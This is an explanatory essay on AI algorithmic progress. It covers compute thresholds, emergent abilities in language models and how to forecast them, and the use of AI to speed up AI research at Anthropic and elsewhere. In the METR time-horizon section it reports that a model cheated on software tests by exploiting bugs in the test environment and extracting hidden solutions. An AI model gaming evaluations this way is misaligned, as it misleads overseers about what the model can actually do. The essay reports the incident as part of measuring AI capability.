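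Patel and Han have no results on LSTMs, because their oldest model was a Transformer. They also find that improvements to the Transformer have brought only modest gains in small models. They suggest that much of this work was instead meant to make large amounts of compute usable. Long training runs on big networks can fail because the adjustments grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. A technique that prevents such failures may be indispensable at the largest scale but show no benefit in a small experiment.

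The quality of training text may matter less at larger scale. A small network can learn only a limited amount, but Patel and Han think a large one can still benefit from a great deal of mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute, but not filtering worked best with enough compute. Data almost certainly still matters at the frontier, however. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before his February 2026 essay, although training compute had not grown much, and he thinks better data is a more likely reason than scale-dependent methods.

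### Many of the ideas came from small experiments

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that researchers did not need enormous amounts of compute to discover the innovations with the largest gains, even if those gains appear only with enormous amounts. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original publication and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

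About half of the innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, AI chips that large companies buy by the tens of thousands. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total and ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

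Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the answer was the same without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took almost no total compute but used machines about as fast as 50 H100s. A research step can therefore require a minimum size of machine as well as a minimum number of operations, as breaking RSA with a quantum computer would.

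Among the innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the typical amount would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Researchers with bigger computers tend to run bigger experiments, so this growth doesn't show that new ideas became that much harder to find. Training compute for notable models grew faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so these experiments took less compute relative to the models that used their results.

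Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the inventors built on, most of the later tests of whether an idea still worked in a large model, and all the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Finding these methods therefore took more compute than the figures show. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more sparingly, so the inventors may not have needed all the compute they used.

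### Finding a method and profiting from it

Barnett measures something different from Gundlach and colleagues. A method's *discovery threshold* is the compute researchers need to find it and recognise that it works. Its *payoff threshold* is the compute at which it beats the existing method by enough to matter. Barnett's figures are mainly about the discovery threshold, while the Transformer's growing gains are about the payoff threshold.

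The Transformer was easy to recognise as an improvement because it already beat its rivals in small experiments, so its inventors did not need to know how much better it would become. On the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM was roughly seven times larger at the 2023 level of compute, which was about 300 times the total for their experiments. They made the discovery on one machine, and other people with much larger budgets received most of the benefit.

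For the correction to Kaplan's rule, the two thresholds were close together. A 7% saving would not have looked important in any small experiment. The February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding the error required a series of expensive runs. On this account, researchers found the mistake soon after it began to cost a lot of money.

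The hardest case is a method that does worse than the existing one at small scale and better at large scale. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10²¹ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A group that tests it only at 10¹⁹ FLOP will find that it needs four times as much compute as the old method, and will probably drop it. If the group also tests it at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, it will see that ratio fall from 16 to 8 to 4. It can then predict the crossing point with about a hundredth of the compute needed to reach it.

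Researchers can therefore lower the discovery threshold by measuring how a method's advantage changes with scale, rather than measuring it only once. But the trend they measure may not continue at larger scales. They also commonly make the reverse mistake of trusting a method that works only at small scale. Ho's essay reports a remark by Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Researchers still have to run a large test before relying on a method, whether it looked weak or strong in small tests.

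Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably becomes useful only above a certain scale. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method produced the recent "reasoning" models. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing a success to learn from, but if it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%. Forethought considers it likely that the method works very poorly below a certain scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Ho similarly thinks such training would have been a waste of time on GPT-2, although people could have had the idea then.

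The distinction also affects what governments could achieve by limiting compute. Barnett concludes that limits alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms dramatically, since even strict ones would have allowed half of the 36 innovations he studied. But he weights each innovation equally, whether it cut compute needs by 5% or by a factor of hundreds. The most valuable one in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer, took relatively little compute to discover. A limit on training runs would have allowed its invention but prevented most of the gain from using it. Forethought agrees, and argues that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress imply.

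### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

So far the assumption has been that the best methods happen to need a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI systems that do AI research, offers another explanation in an appendix.

They begin by accepting that the usual formula is wrong. It treats capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so that doubling either one doubles the result. For contrast, they describe an extreme form of scale dependence:

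capability = min(A, T) × T

Here the lower of the two values sets the limit. With T at 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them further, to 1,000, adds nothing because there is not enough compute to use them. If T then doubles to 200, capability jumps to 40,000. If capability worked this way, progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing, however clever the researchers were.

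But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. People have little incentive to look for methods they can't use, and they couldn't test such methods if they found them. This is one reason we don't live in a world Cunningham and colleagues imagine, where people know how to build a superintelligence but lack the compute to run the method efficiently. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ways to get better results from small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists use the term *directed technical change* to describe how incentives influence what people invent.

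Forethought's account of discovery implies a similar pattern. As compute budgets grow, previously useless methods start to work, and their advantage soon becomes too large to miss. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, a clumsy version might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so its inventor would need little skill to notice the improvement. Inventions would then arrive at about the time compute made them valuable, and it would be hard to tell in hindsight whether growing compute had made progress possible or had only determined its direction.

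Ho is sceptical that large gains are available at a fixed level of compute, because he would expect somebody to have found them already. The results for small models partly support him. Plenty of people worked with small budgets throughout this period and had good reason to make small networks more efficient, yet most of the changes to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute. The 12-fold gain from better text that Patel and Han measured is evidence against his view, since many university groups could afford to work at that scale.

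Both arguments rely on evidence from a period when the largest budgets grew every year and the best-funded researchers had little reason to economise. A few years of heavy spending on research with little growth in training compute would test them better. In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and predicted another age of research from 2026.

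## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models, and whether the jump is real

A developer who trains a larger language model can predict its average error quite accurately, but often cannot say which tasks it will be able to do. This error, called the loss, follows a *scaling law*, a smooth curve like those that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. For their modern Transformer, each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But arithmetic makes up only a tiny part of the training text, so a model could suddenly learn to add without visibly changing the curve.

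### The claim of 2022

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they collected dozens of examples from published tests.

One test consisted of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. In another test, Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, at around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Google's PaLM succeeded at 2.5 × 10²⁴.

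When GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, its developers suspected the network's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training an equally large model that reads in both directions. PaLM later did better with the same left-to-right design and a larger model, so GPT-3's failure came from too little compute rather than a flaw in the method.

The published thresholds are rough because developers train only a few sizes of model. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest. If an ability first shows up in the largest one, it could have started at any level of compute between the two, and a gradual rise would look sudden. Wei and colleagues also expected thresholds to fall as training improved. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the first GPT-3 model to beat guessing was trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Snell,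 Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that a later open model, OpenLLaMA, did so with about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

Some techniques also seemed to help only above a threshold of training compute. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with maths problems only in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Extra training on written instructions made models worse if they had been trained with up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and better if they had been trained with 10²³, although another team soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different type.

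### Fifty steps in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has 50 steps that must all be correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Average number of steps right, out of 50 | Chance that the whole task is right |
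|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the chance of a correct result rises more than a hundredfold. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

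The formula alone produces a steep rise, not an instant jump. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the error rate per step, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% would take about 2,000 times more compute. Over the first three tenfold increases, the chance of a correct result would rise from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53%. This looks like a leap only if there are few models to plot. Schaeffer and colleagues list having few models as a further cause of apparent jumps, along with short tests, since a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

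"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy, which counts only fully correct answers, jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved steadily with size. With enough extra questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

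Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of them. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these rules. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the squared error in its probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

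Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six tests, small models assigned more and more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed near zero or chance, but the researchers could not tell from this when the scores would start to rise. A chain of steps also cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, because each question needs only one choice. On those tests, the scoring argument depends entirely on the rule that a model gets full marks for rating the correct option even slightly above the others.

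### What a smooth score leaves out

A sum or program with 47 of its 50 steps right is little use to someone who needs it to be correct. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother score does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. Snell and colleagues add that what matters in many practical and policy decisions may itself be all-or-nothing. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring argument had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

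How much the sharp score matters depends on whether the user can easily check results. In the 50-step example, a user who can recognise a correct result needs 194 attempts on average at 90% success per step, 13 at 95%, and fewer than two at 99%. A better model saves this user money, so it acts as a multiplier. A user who cannot check the result has no use for a model that is right 8% of the time, and may not have much use for one that is right 60% of the time. For that user, improvement makes little difference until the model is almost always right. The AI-written proofs of 2026 were easier to use where a proof assistant could reject the failures.

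*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer score. The answer depends mostly on the definition of emergence. A forecaster can use the finer score to estimate when a model will reach 99% accuracy per step, but needs the score that jumps to know that 99% is the threshold.

### Thresholds in the training loss

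Some thresholds remain even when tests are scored on a smoother scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning of training. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in each language), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

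For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which began to rise at the same threshold. Snell and colleagues got a similar result with other models on MMLU and on a test of common sense, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jumps.

But these scores rose gradually with more training once the loss had fallen below 2.2. Before that, more training had brought no visible benefit on the four tests. This is good evidence of a threshold but rather poor evidence of a jump. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that collection of text and that way of splitting it into pieces, so it can't be used to locate the threshold for a different series of models.

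Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are simply harder than the other eight. One of those eight asks multiple-choice questions about a given passage. It is much like MMLU but doesn't require outside knowledge, and scores on it improved from the start.

A network can also be too small to do a task at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. Scoring the task differently would not remove that threshold. However, the task is artificial, so it does not show how many everyday abilities depend on depth in this way.

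### Luck in training

Developers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a larger model succeeded because of its size or because it was lucky. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers of several sizes to add numbers, with 200 copies of each size. Copies of the same size differed only in their random *seed*, which determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. The copies trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

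At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well grew gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, so a laboratory that trained one model per size would probably have reported a jump. The groups also remained distinct under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer.

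These results partly support both sides. An individual model either acquires the ability or doesn't, so the jump is more than an effect of scoring. But models don't all acquire it at the same size. Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size, since no single-layer network could handle the longer numbers and highly successful copies suddenly appeared at three layers. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes. An estimate of the minimum based on one model per size would probably have been too high.

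Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, an open language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, every copy reached that level with the 10% mixture.

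Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means that a copy was not producing valid choices. Much of the difference between the two groups was therefore whether they had learned the answer format. A sudden rise in an exam score may reflect a change as small as this.

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from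 seed to seed.

In the plotted training run, the probability the model gave to the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. Those copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score cannot explain the change.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to *attention heads*, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous symbol and another on the symbol to be copied. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy of the model saved after the jump to one saved before it, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. The rest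 of the network had therefore been nearly ready, with one component missing. This resembles the field in which eight easier research steps are held up by the ninth, except that here the model had to learn the missing piece during training, which took a random amount of time.

The researchers also built an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. Networks normally learned it in a series of jumps, but learned it smoothly and almost at once when the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the right inputs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training that appear simultaneously in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

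All these experiments used small models, and nobody outside the largest companies could repeat them on frontier models. But they show that individual abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, warns that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. Developers may therefore not know in advance whether their next model will have a dangerous ability. Several groups have tried to improve these predictions, with some success when the gap in scale is small.

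One approach is to look for success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues let a model attempt each question until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. If the loss on each symbol of the answer follows a scaling law, the success rate should follow

success = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α depend on the task. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in size halves the logarithm of the success rate. The next four models will then succeed 0.3%, 6%, 24% and 49% of the time. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models in the series would usually score zero, and the third would seem to have acquired the ability from nowhere. But anyone who had measured the first two precisely could have predicted the rest.

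Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. Their best prediction was on a programming test, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. For a second series of models, the prediction on the same test was about 3% too high, and on a test of guessing films from emojis it was 19% too high. The 2.4-billion-parameter model needed only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest one they had fitted, and it still failed 94% of the time on the programming test, so they had predicted only the early part of a rise, before people would notice it.

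Their method does not work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any faint sign of ability. It also had problems with eight tasks that used deliberately unusual patterns. On three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps that each follow the formula cannot produce this faster growth, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. The 50-step argument therefore does not explain these five cases. They guess that the network contains several ways to solve the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the network grows. This explanation fits the curves, but they describe their test of it as superficial.

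Snell and colleagues looked for early signs of an ability by *fine-tuning* small models, or training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a higher loss, and so with less compute, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they train on, the earlier this happens. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to almost none to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability.

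They fitted the method to 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The table shows the greatest distance at which it worked. The last column converts this to time, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Barnett reports for notable models.

| Test | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the largest model used in the prediction | Equivalent lead time |
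|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 12 months |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9× | 12 months |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3× | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9× | 5 months |

The larger models already existed when Snell and colleagues made these predictions. A forecast published before such models existed would be stronger evidence. They made one such forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test that all three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 almost completely failed. They predicted that a Llama 2 with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion) would begin to succeed, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

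The main difficulty is predicting when a model will first succeed at a task. Once a model shows some ability, developers can predict much further ahead. Snell and colleagues report that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models that had used 1,000 times less compute, a gap equal to nearly five years of growth in compute. Hu and colleagues put the figure at more than 10,000 times.

The shift that makes this method work also matters for setting thresholds, because a model that fails a test as released may pass it after someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. If the ability is dangerous, the relevant threshold is the lower one, at which a fine-tuned model passes.

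A third group trained no models of its own. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 published models. Three underlying scores explained about 97% of the variation in the models' results on a set of standard tests. Within each family of models, the main score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these scores to performance on a harder task.

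Ruan and colleagues studied around 100 models instead of four or five and found that some supposed jumps were smooth curves. They report that they could predict these curves from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, fitting the curve only to models weaker than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. However, that prediction relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. The method could let researchers skip a difficult evaluation, but they could not have made the prediction in this form before GPT-4 existed.

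The most recent attempt predicts when an ability will appear within a training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. This ability depends on an attention head that focuses on the previous symbol. The order in which the networks formed that head almost exactly matched the order in which they later acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A forecast based only on the networks' size and settings would have been the same for all 30.

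The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. Howe recorded his predictions before he had the data, which few others in this field have done. He also tested the method on a language in which the early head was useful on its own, with networks that could not acquire the full ability. The head still formed and gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that also required the next part of the mechanism to be present gave no false alarms. To use this method on a large model, a developer would need to know which internal change precedes the ability in question, and would get the warning only after paying for much of the training run.

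## AI systems that do AI research: a faster pace or newly possible steps

AI research is one of the abilities that developers most want to forecast, because a model that is good at it can help build its successors. Companies already use AI for much of the programming this research involves. They usually express the benefit as a speed-up, which is a good measure if AI does the same tasks as people, only faster, but a poor one if AI still can't do some necessary task or if it makes possible an experiment that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

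### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, models how much AI could speed up research. He divides a project into tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and analysing data. In his model, the effect of AI depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how much more it achieves per dollar than people on those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the project.

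A parameter θ (theta) sets how strong the bottlenecks are. When θ is 1, overall output is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, output is a harmonic mean, which is also how average speed works over equal distances. A driver who covers half the distance at 100 km/h and half at 10 km/h averages only 18 km/h, and even infinite speed on the first half would raise the average only to 20 km/h. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about −1. However, they compared people of different ability within teams and did not compare people to machines.

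Suppose people do all the tasks at first, and AI then takes over a share γ of them at C times the output per dollar. With θ at −1 and an unchanged budget, Jones's equation for the rate of progress reduces to

speed-up = 1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times as cost-effective | AI infinitely cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.8× |
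| 50% | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× |
| 90% | 6.8× | 28× | 100× |
| 99% | 9.6× | 84× | 10,000× |
| 100% | 10× | 100× | No limit |

With half the tasks automated and AI 100 times as cost-effective, the laboratory spends 91% of its budget on people and 9% on AI. Each task people still do gets 1.8 times as much work as before, and each automated task gets 18 times as much. Much of the gain therefore comes from people moving to the tasks AI cannot do. If they could not move, the speed-up would be just under 2 instead of 3.3 with half the tasks automated, and 9 instead of 28 with 90% automated. Jones assumes people are equally productive at every task. But a programmer whose work AI takes over may not be good at choosing experiments, so the speed-ups in the table are probably too high.

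Jones argues that automating more tasks usually matters more than getting much better at a few. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In one of his examples, people start with half the tasks, and machines account for a third of research spending. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely good at them. If AI takes over 80% of them, a tenfold improvement in machine productivity is enough.

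Anthropic has met such a bottleneck in practice. As Claude writes more code, human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In this model, steady automation can also look sudden. Suppose AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people and takes over another tenth of the tasks each year. After five years, research is 3.3 times as fast as at the start. In the tenth year, as AI takes over the last tenth, research goes from 28 to 100 times its starting speed. Automating these last tasks has a larger effect because they are the only ones still slowing research down, even though they are no harder than the others in this example.

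Jones assumes that people can do every task, so AI can only make research faster or cheaper in his model. But when θ is zero or below, progress stops if any necessary task has no output. If an AI system began doing a necessary task that nobody could do before, progress would start from zero, so the change could not be expressed as a multiple of the earlier pace.

### Longer tasks and the limits of the tests

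METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons mainly from software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a human programmer takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

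METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about its revised figures, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The recent values are very uncertain because the best models can complete nearly all the test's tasks. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR puts its horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is treated, and considers neither figure reliable.

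A model's horizon also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Failures add up over a long project, as in the 50-step example, so someone has to check the work along the way or the AI has to catch its own mistakes.

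METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, whereas much research is neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmark trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for this work also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, but the shorter horizons on internal work are good evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate how much real research AI can take over.

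Another test by METR compares the cost of research by AI and by people. It measures the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. METR chose a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each further 1% increase in speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

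METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised program. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so AI was better value only for small improvements. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the AI-generated ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why models that succeed at cheap tasks may still fail at expensive ones.

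Judgement is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. But making one good decision is easier than carrying out a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an AI system can do most of the tasks in a project and still produce little of value.

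OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and its definition leaves out the kind of judgement that the original authors found lacking in the two case studies. The company hopes to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

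### How much faster is Anthropic?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models rated it. Under Jones's formula, AI that did 26% of the tasks at 100 times the output per dollar would make research 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely good AI on the same tasks would raise that only to 1.8. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore rise more than 26-fold in six months without doubling the overall pace.

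In its public report in August, Anthropic described the benefit of AI to its research as significant but still short of a twofold speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that report.

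METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reached a similar figure with newer data, including results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company has made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate.

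Scores can also rise because a company trains larger models, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If compute growth accounted for half of the earlier progress and continued at the same rate, everything else would have had to become three times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. The speed-up in research could therefore be larger than the headline figure.

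The speedup could also be much smaller. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves most readily.

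Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the assessment, and its access to unreleased models makes its conclusion more valuable than an estimate from public data. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of that conclusion.

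Whether the change looks sudden also depends on access to unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The trend looks like a continuing acceleration when unreleased models are included. thezvi also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

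Uncertainties this large will make it hard to apply any safety rule that depends on whether the pace has doubled. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

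### Work that nobody would have done without AI

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates: in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

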